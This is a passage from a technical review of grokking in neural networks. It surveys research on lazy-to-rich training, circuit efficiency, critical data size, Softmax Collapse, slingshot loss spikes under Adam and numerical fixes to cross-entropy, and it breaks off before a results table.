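Kumar and colleagues lowered s in three set-ups that normally grok, which were MNIST with enlarged weights, the student network of Liu and colleagues, and a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The delay shrank gradually and then disappeared in all three, although the starting weights were as large as before. In the transformer, it was gone at s = 0.15. Weight decay and s had opposite effects on the delay. The transformer grokked with s = 0.5 and λ = 1. Raising λ to 5 removed the delay, and raising s to 1.4 as well brought it back. They suggest that weight decay shortens the delay because it forces the features to change.

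Their main example has no weight decay at all. A two-layer network learns the function

y = ½ (β · x)²

where x is a list of D random numbers and β is a fixed direction that the network has to discover. The network is

f(x) = (s/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2) h²

where N is the number of hidden units and wᵢ are the weights of unit i. When ε is small, the units are nearly linear, so the starting features are poorly suited to a quadratic target. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn the function, while a network that adapts its features needs only on the order of D. Between these two amounts, the network can generalize only if it changes its features.

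Kumar and colleagues trained the network with simple gradient descent on the squared error. It first fitted the training examples largely with linear functions, which made the test loss rise. After about 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, its weights began to line up with β and the test loss fell. A larger s or a smaller ε lengthened the delay. The weight norm grew during training, so the delay cannot have ended because the weights shrank.

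The role of ε supports Liu and colleagues' explanation of grokking in modular arithmetic. In both accounts, a network groks when its initial features match the task poorly. Kumar and colleagues also tested this by keeping the inputs fixed and varying how well the labels matched the initial features. The network generalized at once on well-matched labels, grokked on moderately matched ones, and never generalized on the worst-matched ones with the data it had.

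The same pattern appears in modular arithmetic. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) trained a two-layer network by gradient descent on the whole training set, with squared error and no regularization. The network grokked with a training fraction of 49%, and the norms of its weight matrices began to grow just as it started to generalize.

Gromov could also identify the features that the network learned. He derived a formula for weights that solve modular addition, in which each hidden unit holds a cosine wave over the numbers 0 to p − 1:

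cos(2πkn/p + φ)

where n is the number, k sets the frequency and φ is a phase. Each unit adds the waves for its two inputs n and m and squares the result, which produces a wave in n + m. The output layer combines the waves from all the units so that they reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Gradient descent found nearly the same weights. The periodic pattern was absent when the network first fitted its training data and formed only as it grokked, as the lazy-to-rich theory predicts.

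These results don't settle what role the weight norm plays in grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between the two as widely observed but the causal relationship as unclear. The norm plausibly matters where it determines how lazy training is. This would explain why enlarging the weights delays grokking, and why changing s can remove the delay at the same starting norm.

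### Large starting weights without weight decay

Runs with large α and λ = 0 are a harder test of the theory. Without weight decay, nothing shrinks the weights, so the switching time (ln α)/λ is infinite. With squared error, the gradient also vanishes once the network fits its training data, so a fully lazy network should stay at its first solution. The student network with α = 2 fits this prediction, since it did not generalize within 100,000 steps. But the molecule network generalized after about 10,000 steps with α = 3 and no decay.

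Kumar and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two. The lazy approximation holds only while the weights stay close to where they started, and the squared distance they have to move to fit the training labels y is roughly

‖θ − θ₀‖² ≈ yᵀK⁻¹y

where K is the matrix of inner products between the NTK features of the training examples. If the starting features suit the labels badly, this distance is large and the approximation breaks down during training. A network can then leave the lazy phase without weight decay, but this should become harder as the scale grows. The polynomial experiment agrees: the delay lengthened with s, and in the limit of infinite s the network stays lazy and its final test loss is poor. For the molecules, Liu and colleagues show training runs only at α = 1 and α = 3, so it is unknown whether a larger α would have prevented generalization there too.

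Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so training never stops completely. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier proofs that gradient descent eventually approaches the same kind of large-margin solution even without weight decay. To find out how long this takes, they repeated their modular addition experiment with λ = 0. At a constant learning rate the loss soon falls extremely slowly, so they divided the learning rate by the current loss, making the rate rise as the loss fell. They measured time t as the sum of all the learning rates used.

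Test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% as t went from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Here t measures time, not steps. At the constant learning rate of 0.002 used in the other runs, reaching t = 10¹⁰⁰ would take about 5 × 10¹⁰² steps. With λ = 0.0001, the same network generalized at a t of about 20,000.

Such numbers arise because the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the logit margin grows. In a linear classifier, the weights therefore grow only like ln t, which is about 230 even at t = 10¹⁰⁰. Squared error has no such exponential slowdown, which helps explain why Gromov's network could grok under simple gradient descent. The original division run needed only about a million steps with cross-entropy and no weight decay, but it used Adam, which enlarges small gradients.

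### Delays without a switch

The theory fits the standard transformer experiment less well than the success of s suggests. Kumar and colleagues compared a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW to its own linear approximation. The two diverged early in training, so that phase was not strictly lazy, but the transformer still grokked later. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the move from lazy to rich training is a "sufficient but not necessary mechanism" and that the effect of adaptive optimizers is still poorly understood.

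Linear models that grok, such as the ridge regression model of Xu and colleagues, are a second exception because they have no hidden features to change. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) reports that generalization can be delayed without large starting weights or weight decay. The model in that paper classifies an input x by the sign of w · x + b and was trained by simple gradient descent on an exponential loss.

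As training continues, the examples nearest the boundary between the classes come to dominate the gradient. If many more of them belong to one class than to the other, they push the bias b away from zero, the value that generalizes best in this set-up, and shift the boundary by |b|/‖w‖. Since b settles at a fixed value while ‖w‖ grows like ln t, the growth of the weights eventually shrinks the shift and ends the delay in this model. The shift shrinks only about as fast as 1/ln t, so test accuracy recovers slowly.

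## Training fraction and how easily the data are memorized

Removing a sixth of the training data can delay generalization more than halving the weight decay does. Power and colleagues measured this on S₅, the group of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network had to find the single reordering that has the same effect as two in a row, so the full table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 equations. Near a training fraction of 25–30%, each one-point reduction (144 fewer equations) raised the median time to reach 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. These increases compound, so going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by 1.4⁵ to 1.5⁵, or about 5.4 to 7.6. A network that needs 20,000 steps at 30% would need roughly 110,000 to 150,000 at 25%.

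The time to memorize hardly changed: the networks reached 99% training accuracy after 1,000 to 10,000 steps, usually a little sooner with less data. Nearly all the extra time therefore fell between memorization and generalization. Power and colleagues saw a similar exponential pattern on every task that their networks learned, though some tasks needed more data than others. Operations that give the same result in either order, such as addition, tended to need less than similar operations that don't, such as subtraction. This may be partly because a transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs.

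Grokking disappears when there is enough training data. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 equations. With about 2,000 training equations, the network memorized them within 500 steps and generalized after about 3,500. As the training set grew, the time to generalize fell to about 500 steps, so training and test accuracy rose almost together. With 1,500 equations or fewer, test accuracy stayed below 50%.

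### Circuit efficiency

Even after a network fits its training data perfectly by memorizing, further training can replace that solution with the rule, but only when there is enough data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that this happens because the rule then produces large logits more efficiently than memorization does. They use "circuit" for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, and call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces logits of the same size with a smaller weight norm.

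Once every training answer is correct, larger logits still reduce the cross-entropy loss, but weight decay penalizes the larger weights that produce them. If a network contains both a memorizing and a generalizing circuit, training can improve this trade-off by strengthening the more efficient circuit, which produces the same logits with smaller weights, and weakening the other. Training accuracy stays perfect, but test accuracy rises if the more efficient circuit is the one that generalizes.

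Varma and colleagues worked out the best division between the two circuits in a simple model. Both circuits give the same logits on the training examples, and training scales their outputs by the factors s_gen and s_mem. P_gen and P_mem are the norms that the circuits need when these factors equal 1. As in the previous section, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by cᴸ, so scaling a circuit's output by s takes a norm of s^(1/L) · P. The training loss depends only on the sum s_gen + s_mem, and the best division of a given sum is the one with the smallest weight decay penalty:

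minimize (s_gen^(1/L) · P_gen)² + (s_mem^(1/L) · P_mem)²

If L is less than 2, both circuits survive, each with strength proportional to P^(−2L/(2−L)). With L = 1.2, the exponent is −3, so a memorizing circuit that needs twice the norm of the other is an eighth as strong. If L is 2 or more, only the more efficient circuit survives.

In a simulation of this model with L = 1.2 and P_mem = 2P_gen, the test loss fell late only when the generalizing circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn than the memorizing circuit. When it was more efficient but learned at the same speed, training and test loss fell together. When it was slower but less efficient, the test loss never fell.

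### Deriving the critical data size

The number of training examples, n, affects the cost of the two circuits differently. A network that computes the rule already answers a new example correctly, so its weights can stay the same. A network that has memorized its examples will probably get the new one wrong, and must use extra norm to fit it. P_mem therefore grows with n, while P_gen stays constant. With only a handful of examples, memorizing them should be cheaper than computing the rule. The critical data size n_c is the crossover point, where the two costs are equal:

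P_mem(n_c) = P_gen

Below n_c, weight decay favours memorization, and above it, the rule.

To test how the norm each kind of circuit needs changes with the training set size n, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with only one kind of circuit. They trained some on random answers, which a network can only memorize, and others on addition modulo 113 with large training sets. For the second group, they checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the wave-based method that solves the task. For logits of a given size, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm as n grew, while the norm of the generalizing networks did not depend on n. The required norms also varied considerably between random seeds, so the critical data size differs from run to run.

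The strength of weight decay, λ, does not appear in the crossover equation, so the theory predicts that λ changes how long grokking takes but not how much data it needs. This seems to conflict with Power and colleagues, who found that weight decay more than halved the data needed on S₅ compared with most other changes to training. However, they compared a weight decay of 1 with none at all, a case the theory does not cover. They also stopped training after 100,000 steps, so some networks without weight decay may have had enough data but too little time.

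### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory also implies that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table for addition modulo 113, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this "ungrokking". The remaining equations still followed the rule, but there were so few that memorizing them took a smaller weight norm than computing the rule.

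The researchers only removed training examples and did not train the network on a new task, which often makes networks forget an old one. Test accuracy dropped sharply over a narrow range of training set sizes, and this range was almost the same for every λ, as the theory predicts. This drop, called ungrokking, also occurred on many of the nine other tasks they tried, and on most of the ten tasks, the size at which it occurred did not depend on λ. Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for circuit efficiency because the theory predicted it before anyone had reported it, as far as the researchers knew.

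Varma and colleagues also looked for "semi-grokking", a delayed rise to a test accuracy well below 100%. Under the theory, semi-grokking is possible near n_c but not guaranteed, because the two circuits are about equally efficient there and the network may either keep a mixture of both or settle on one. They trained networks with ten random seeds at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 equations. At least six of the 200 runs clearly semi-grokked, including one that ended at a test accuracy of 83%.

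Some of these results might change with longer training. In one run with 1,532 training equations, test accuracy stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues speculate that training found a more efficient version of the generalizing circuit, and expect that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalized fully with more time. Zhu and colleagues' networks failed to generalize with 1,500 equations, almost as many as in that run, so the threshold they report probably depends on how long they trained.

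The critical data size also depends on the weights training starts from. Networks that started from random weights needed about 2,000 equations to reach a test accuracy of 70%, while networks that had already learned the rule stayed at that level with only 800 to 1,000. At small data sizes, the networks that started with the rule also reached a lower training loss than those trained from scratch, so training from random weights had missed a better solution. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical data size "an oversimplified concept".

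Circuit efficiency doesn't explain why the generalizing circuit develops more slowly, or why the delay grows so steeply as data become scarce. With less data, the two circuits differ less in efficiency, which presumably weakens the pressure to switch to the generalizing one, but Varma and colleagues leave the steepness as an open question. The theory also relies on weight decay, so it doesn't cover the original division run, which used none. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself tends to favour efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this tendency.

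### Compact codes and useless inputs

If the delay occurs only when the data are easy to memorize, a different encoding of the same equations should be able to remove it. Networks without attention usually receive each number as a list of zeros with a single 1, so two numbers modulo 113 take up 226 inputs. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) replaced each list with a random code of 14 zeros and ones, which cut the inputs to 28. Training and test accuracy then rose together, without weight decay.

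The new encoding makes memorizing harder without revealing anything about arithmetic, because the codes are random. In the usual encoding, each number has its own weights in the first layer, and the network can adjust them without affecting its answers for other numbers in that position. With compact codes, the numbers share weights. Prieto and colleagues conclude that modular addition groks only with certain input representations. However, compact codes also make the network smaller. With 200 units in the first hidden layer, they reduce the number of weights leading into that layer from 45,200 to 5,600. Song and Ye's smaller transformers also generalized without delay, so network size may explain part of the result.

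Making the training data easier to memorize can create or lengthen the delay before a network generalizes. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, added 10 to 40 random bits to each input in six arithmetic tasks modulo 7. The bits had nothing to do with the answer, but the network could use them to tell training examples apart. There are only 49 pairs of numbers modulo 7, while even ten bits have 1,024 possible combinations. A network can fit its training examples by relying on the random bits, but it has to learn to ignore the bits before it can generalize.

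The gap between reaching 95% training accuracy and reaching 95% test accuracy grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits. Over all six tasks, the logarithm of the gap had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of added bits. The experiments used only five different numbers of bits, including zero, so they are better evidence of a steep increase than of an exact exponential law.

Miller and colleagues also produced grokking in linear regression, using two training points and three misleading inputs. This required an unusual initialization, with a weight of 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each misleading one. Validation accuracy was well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000, then caught up. The model did not grok without weight decay.

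### Wrong answers in the training data

When some training labels are corrupted, the rule no longer fits every example, and the network must either memorize the exceptions or fail to fit them. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) replaced a share of the training labels for modular addition with random ones, then trained two-layer networks on the data with a squared error loss.

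Doshi and colleagues trained a network without weight decay on half of the data, with 35% of the training answers replaced by false ones. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the training and the test set, so it had learned the rule and also memorized the false answers. They traced these two abilities to different hidden units. In some units, the weights formed regular waves, like those in Gromov's solution. When they removed the least wave-like units first, accuracy on the false answers fell but test accuracy stayed high. When they removed the most wave-like units first, the network no longer generalized but still gave most of the false answers it had memorized.

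With suitable weight decay, the network first grokked in the usual way, fitting both the true and the false training answers, and then stopped reproducing the false ones. Its test accuracy was then about 100% but its training accuracy only about 65%, because it gave the correct answer even where the training data had a false one. Circuit efficiency is a natural explanation, although Varma and colleagues developed it for cross-entropy loss. The weights that implement the general rule produce all the true answers, however many there are, but each false answer needs weights of its own.

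Doshi and colleagues found that with too little data or too many false training answers, the network memorized all its training answers and stayed at chance on the test set. With a larger training fraction, it could still learn the rule with a higher share of false answers. With ample data, networks corrected some of the false answers even without weight decay. But very strong weight decay eventually shrank the weights so far that the network lost the rule too.

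### Near the point of exact fitting

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* derives how the delay depends on the ratio of noise inputs to training examples in a small model. The task is to tell two classes apart, labelled y = +1 and −1. One input, the core feature, equals εy. It always reveals the class, but the signal is faint when ε is small. The other d inputs, z, are random noise unrelated to the class. The model is

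f(x) = uvεy + w · z

where training adjusts the numbers u and v and the vector w to reduce the squared error.

In a finite training set, the noise inputs happen to correlate with the labels, so the model can use them to memorize. If there are more noise inputs than examples (d > n), they can fit all the labels exactly. No error is then left from which to learn the core feature, and test accuracy ends at chance level. If d is below n, a share of the error of about 1 − d/n remains. The model uses it to learn the core feature slowly, on a time scale of

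ℓ = 1 / (2ε(1 − d/n))

The delay is a time scale ℓ multiplied by a factor that depends on the starting weights, the weight decay and the target accuracy. For ε = 0.01 and d = 360, ℓ falls from 500 to 100 when the number of examples rises from 400 to 720.

As n approaches d, the model must also learn the core feature more completely to generalize. The model fits the training labels with large noise weights, which disturb its answers to new examples. To reach 95% test accuracy, the core coefficient εuv must rise to about 62% of its full value when d/n is 0.5, to 83% when d/n is 0.9, and to nearly 100% as d/n approaches 1. This takes time beyond ℓ, so the model can learn most of the core feature and still do poorly on new examples.

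*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* also shows that weight decay can lengthen the delay, the opposite of its effect in the 1/λ law. The paper's model groks with λ = 0. Its core coefficient starts small and has to grow, and weight decay hinders that growth. With ε = 0.01, n = 400 and d = 360, a weight decay of just 0.001 kept the model from ever reaching 95% test accuracy. In the ridge regression model of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, weight decay removes large starting weights that prevent generalization.

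The model receives the core feature as one of its inputs, whereas a network learning modular arithmetic has to construct its features. The formula therefore can't predict the S₅ measurements, but it shows how a delay can rise steeply as the training set shrinks towards a threshold.

### The search for a threshold in text

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues tried to extend the idea of a critical data size to language. They defined it as the smallest number of examples with which a model fits its training data and reaches its eventual level of test accuracy. They expected models to grok near this size, only memorize with less data, and generalize without a delay with much more.

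Zhu and colleagues tested this on IMDb and Yelp reviews, using small transformers that classify text. To make the models grok, they multiplied the standard starting weights by ten, used a weight decay of only 0.01, and turned off dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly disabling units during training. With these settings, a one-layer transformer quickly fitted its IMDb training reviews but stayed at chance on new ones. After about 350,000 steps, its test accuracy jumped to about 87%.

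Grokking on Yelp also required cutting the training set to 10% of its normal size, because with more data the model learned and generalized at the same time. The smaller training set lowered the final accuracy by only about 5%.

The threshold was much less distinct than in modular addition. With fewer IMDb reviews than the supposed critical size, test accuracy was already about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, and it rose gradually as the researchers added data. A partial rule helps much more in judging reviews, where some words are usually positive or negative, than in modular addition. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the size of the datasets and the complexity of language make the transition smoother. They also found that larger models needed more IMDb reviews to generalize well.

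They conjecture that grokking also occurs in large language models, but too quickly to notice because these models are trained on so much data and with more regularization. Their experiments don't test this. The experiments slowed generalization in small classifiers trained many times on the same reviews, whereas large language models learn to predict text, most of which is seldom repeated.

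## Rounding errors and slingshots in training without weight decay

The original division run generalized without weight decay, so explanations of grokking that rely on weight decay do not cover it. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) repeated this kind of run and found that the training loss spiked repeatedly after memorization instead of staying near zero. Test accuracy tended to jump at the spikes. Other researchers later traced the spikes to a rounding error in how standard software computes the cross-entropy loss. The same error can stop a network from learning before it generalizes, so grokking also depends on the number format used for the loss and on Adam's small constant ε.

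### The slingshot cycle

Thilak and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, λ = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but validation accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000.

After memorization, the norm of the last layer's weights went through a repeating cycle. It grew fast while the training loss stayed low and the features (the outputs of the earlier layers) hardly changed. Then the network suddenly misclassified some training examples, the loss spiked and the features changed quickly. The norm levelled off until the next phase of growth. Thilak and colleagues call each cycle a slingshot, and a run usually has several. In one set of experiments, they observed both slingshots and generalization on all 18 arithmetic datasets.

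Slingshots appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which all divide the gradient by a running average of its recent size. They did not appear with SGD or with Adagrad, whose divisor adds up the sizes of all past gradients and so never shrinks. On modular division, SGD with momentum also failed to generalize at any of three learning rates, even though Thilak and colleagues trained it for 1.5 million steps, three times as long as their Adam runs.

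They then varied ε, the constant Adam adds to its divisor. Smaller values produced more slingshots and earlier grokking. The networks without slingshots did not grok, and with ε = 10⁻⁵ neither slingshots nor grokking appeared within 500,000 updates.

This doesn't prove that slingshots cause grokking, because ε also affects the speed of learning. When gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam's divisor is nearly constant, so its steps shrink along with the gradients. A large ε could prevent grokking in this way even if slingshots contributed nothing. Prieto and colleagues found that too large an ε can stop grokking before any rounding error does. The cut-off also depends on the task. On an artificial classification problem, Thilak and colleagues got their best validation accuracy with ε = 10⁻⁵, in a run that had a slingshot.

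Networks can also generalize without slingshots. When Thilak and colleagues increased the weight decay towards 1, the slingshots and the delay both disappeared. In another experiment, they rescaled the last layer's weights and inputs to length 1. With suitably scaled logits, the network trained stably and still grokked on division. They concluded that slingshots may help mainly by stopping the weight norm from growing out of control, and that there are probably more efficient ways to do this.

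### How a gradient rounds to zero

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is p − 1 for the correct answer and p for any other answer, where p is the probability the network gives that answer. Since the probabilities add up to 1, these gradients add up to zero, so the upward push on the correct logit equals the total downward push on the others.

Computer arithmetic can break this balance. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the next number the format can represent after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012. If a program adds 0.00000003 to 1, the result rounds back to 1, the nearest number available. The small number is lost because 1 is so much larger. On its own, it could be stored accurately, since the format can hold values down to about 10⁻³⁸.

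Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give an example with a logit of 9 for the correct answer and −9 for each of two wrong ones. To avoid huge exponentials, standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all three, which leaves 0, −18 and −18. Their exponentials are 1, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.52 × 10⁻⁸, which should sum to about 1.00000003, but in 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to exactly 1. The correct answer therefore gets a probability of exactly 1, and the gradient for its logit is 1 − 1 = 0.

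| | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 32-bit gradient | 0 | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ |

Prieto and colleagues named this error Softmax Collapse. It also sets the example's loss to exactly zero. The gradients for the wrong answers remain because the program doesn't subtract 1 when computing them.

Whether an example collapses depends on its logit margin. Barron and colleagues define the margin m so that e⁻ᵐ is the sum of the wrong answers' exponentials after the subtraction, which makes m about 17.3 in the example. The collapse begins when e⁻ᵐ is too small to change 1:

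| Number format | Significant binary digits | Margin at which the gradient becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 8 | 5.5 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.6 |
| 64-bit | 53 | 36.7 |

Each threshold is the number of digits times ln 2. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, instead give 23 ln 2, or about 16, for the 32-bit format. They count any term below 2⁻²³ as lost, although a term between 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²³ is more than halfway to the next number and normally rounds up. They also measure the margin from the largest wrong logit, whereas Barron and colleagues combine all the wrong logits. The difference matters little in practice because margins keep growing after memorization and soon pass both thresholds.

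### Collapse before generalization

Prieto and colleagues tested whether Softmax Collapse prevents grokking by training a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With a training fraction of 40%, test accuracy stayed at chance. With more data, it rose until a large share of the training examples had collapsed. It stopped rising earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic, and earlier still in 16-bit. They also took a network that was generalizing normally and removed the correct answers' gradients from epoch 6,000 onwards. Its test accuracy stopped improving in much the same way.

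Margins become this large because, once every training answer is correct, scaling up all the logits lowers the loss without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues found that weight updates soon point largely in the direction that scales up the logits, especially in the last layer, and that an optimizer removing this part of the gradient avoids the delay. Weight decay pulls the weights back along the same direction, which they think is why it produces grokking so reliably.

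They also designed StableMax, a replacement for softmax that avoids extreme numbers. Instead of eˣ, it uses

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

and divides by the sum as before. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, the values are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the probability of the correct answer is 10/10.2, or 98%. The gradient of its logit is now about −0.002 instead of zero. With StableMax, the network that had stayed at chance with 40% of the equations grokked without weight decay. The method also worked on sparse parity and with transformers.

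StableMax prevents rounding errors, but it also makes the gradient shrink as a power of the logits rather than exponentially. The exponential shrinking led to Lyu and colleagues' extremely long training times, so StableMax would speed up learning even with perfect arithmetic. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit softmax is a cleaner test of rounding because it doesn't change the loss function. The switch let test accuracy rise further at intermediate training fractions, but at 40% the network still didn't grok.

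### What StableMax implies about the weight norm

The StableMax networks' weight norms grew substantially as the networks generalized. Networks trained by Gromov and by Kumar and colleagues had already grokked with growing norms under squared error, and StableMax extends this to a loss designed for classification. A network can therefore grok without its norm shrinking. The account in *Omnigrok*, where the norm has to fall to wc, can at most describe some set-ups, such as those with weight decay and ordinary cross-entropy.

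Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, suggests why the norm matters so much in those set-ups. Larger weights usually produce larger logits, and under cross-entropy the larger logits may be the main cause of delayed generalization. To separate the two, Truong trained small networks on modular addition with the weight norm held constant. Raising the norm by 15% multiplied the time to grok by about 3.4, for example from 3,675 to 12,600 steps at modulus 59. Truong then kept the higher norm but divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss, to return them to their original size. This removed 83% of the extra time at modulus 59 and 89% at modulus 97. The time to memorize hardly changed, so the smaller logits did not simply speed up all learning.

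These norms were low enough to avoid Softmax Collapse, so large logits can evidently delay generalization while the correct answers' gradients are small, well before any of them rounds to zero. This explanation also fits the StableMax result, because large logits shrink the gradients much less under StableMax than under softmax.

Under squared error, where the targets fix the size of the logits, the same increase in the norm had only about half the effect. Truong does not identify what causes the remaining effect.

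### From a rounding error to a loss spike

Prieto and colleagues suspected that slingshots help a network escape from Softmax Collapse, but left open how. Liu, Cao and colleagues proposed a mechanism that they call numerical feature inflation. It takes place in the last layer, where the logit for answer k is the inner product of a weight vector Wₖ and the features h:

zₖ = Wₖ · h

The gradient of Wₖ is the gradient of the logit times h. In exact arithmetic, the gradients of the logits add up to zero, so simple gradient descent never moves the average of all the weight vectors, W̄. After Softmax Collapse, they add up to a small positive number δ instead, the total probability of the wrong answers. Each training step then shifts the average by

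ΔW̄ = −(ηδ/K) h̄

where K is the number of possible answers and h̄ is the average feature vector. The average weight vector drifts in the direction opposite to the average features.

Once W̄ drifts away from zero, the gradient with respect to the features contains the extra term δW̄, so training moves the features in the direction of −W̄. The two averages point in opposite directions and make each other grow, so both grow exponentially as long as δ changes slowly.

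At first, the growth barely affects the loss, because the product W̄ · h̄ is part of every logit and adding the same number to all logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Liu, Cao and colleagues observed that even the correct answers' logits became strongly negative.

But the features of examples with a higher probability on the wrong answers drift faster, because their δ is larger. Eventually, the features of examples with the same answer spread so far apart that some come close to the boundary with another answer. When the margin of such an example falls below the threshold, the gradient of its correct answer suddenly returns.

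Adam responds to the returning gradient with an oversized step. Its divisor is based on recent gradients, and these have been tiny during the collapse. Liu, Cao and colleagues estimated the step for a single weight whose gradient jumps from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. In their set-up, Adam's average of recent gradients keeps 90% of its old value at each step, and its average of squared gradients keeps 95%:

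m = 0.9 × 3 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.46 × 10⁻⁸

√v = √(0.95 × (3 × 10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷)²) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

step = 0.001 × m / (√v + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴

The measured steps at a spike were also about 4 × 10⁻⁴, up from about 10⁻⁵ just before it. So many weights move this far at once that the network's answers become almost random and the loss jumps to the level of guessing. The larger gradients then raise Adam's averages again, its steps return to normal, and the cycle can restart.

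The estimate explains the size of the step at the spike better than the sizes of earlier steps. For a constant gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹, the same formula gives a step of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than twenty times the measured value. The real gradients before a spike may have partly cancelled out from one step to the next, which a constant gradient cannot represent.

### Tests of the mechanism

In the simplest test, computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic and leaving the weights in 32-bit removed the spikes. This counts against what Thilak and colleagues had suspected, that the curvature of the loss flings the weights away, because computing the same loss more precisely should hardly change its curvature.

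Other interventions targeted individual steps of the mechanism. Liu, Cao and colleagues subtracted the average from the logit gradients so they summed to zero again, and the spikes disappeared. Subtracting the average features just before the last layer, as part of batch normalization, also removed the spikes.

To test the role of step size, the researchers switched from Adam to simple gradient descent once the loss had reached exactly zero. They set the learning rate to 100,000, which is Adam's learning rate of 0.001 divided by its ε of 10⁻⁸. A spike occurred at about the same epoch as with Adam, but the network never recovered from it. A spike therefore does not require an adaptive optimizer, but at ordinary learning rates simple gradient descent takes steps far too small to cause one.

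The mathematical argument is less complete than these tests because it assumes simple gradient descent and a very symmetrical arrangement of the features, while the slingshot experiments mostly use Adam. It also requires the probability of the wrong answers to fall slowly. Liu, Cao and colleagues use this condition to explain why ResNet18 had no slingshots on CIFAR-10 images, while four other networks had them in all 20 runs.

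Training on small batches can also prevent spikes. In one network trained on batches of 256 images, Softmax Collapse had affected about half of the training images after a million steps, but the rest kept Adam's averages from shrinking too far. The average features still grew rapidly in that run. Softmax Collapse also affects some highly predictable words in language-model training.

Slingshots may also start without rounding errors. *the slingshot helps with learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes slingshots in networks with one hidden layer that learn sparse parity with the hinge loss. This loss is exactly zero once the margin is large enough, so gradients can vanish and return without any rounding error. Gradients that vanish and return may therefore be the more general cause, and Softmax Collapse may be how this happens under cross-entropy.

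### Correcting the cross-entropy

Barron and colleagues removed the rounding error by rearranging the calculation. The exact gradient of the correct answer's logit has two equivalent forms:

1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1 = −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Standard software uses the form on the left, where e⁻ᵐ is lost to rounding when it is added to 1. The corrected version uses the form on the right, which keeps e⁻ᵐ in the numerator even if the denominator rounds to 1. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, this restores the gradient of about −3.05 × 10⁻⁸. The loss needs a similar rearrangement. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correction works up to a margin of about 88, where e⁻ᵐ becomes too small to store. Unlike StableMax, the correction leaves the loss function mathematically unchanged.

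With the corrected loss, Barron and colleagues could also isolate the effect of ε. Adam's normalized step is roughly g/(|g| + ε) for a gradient g. While g is much larger than ε, the step has a size of about 1 no matter how small g becomes. Once g is much smaller than ε, the step shrinks along with it, and weight decay can balance it. After memorization the gradients shrink like e⁻ᵐ, so with weight decay the margin should stop growing at about

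m ≈ ln(1/ε)

With the default ε = 10⁻⁸, the margin's limit is 18.4, slightly above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6, so a network trained with these settings undergoes Softmax Collapse just before its margin would level off. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the limit is 16.1, and training settles without spikes.

The limit holds only with weight decay. Without it, the margin keeps growing, so this formula does not explain why Thilak and colleagues saw no slingshots at ε = 10⁻⁵. Liu, Cao and colleagues confirmed that result and attribute it to smaller steps. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ in their estimate for a single weight reduces the step at the spike from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

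Barron and colleagues compared different losses and number formats by training a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 31. All runs used a weight decay of 1 and a training fraction of 50%, with three to five seeds for each setting:

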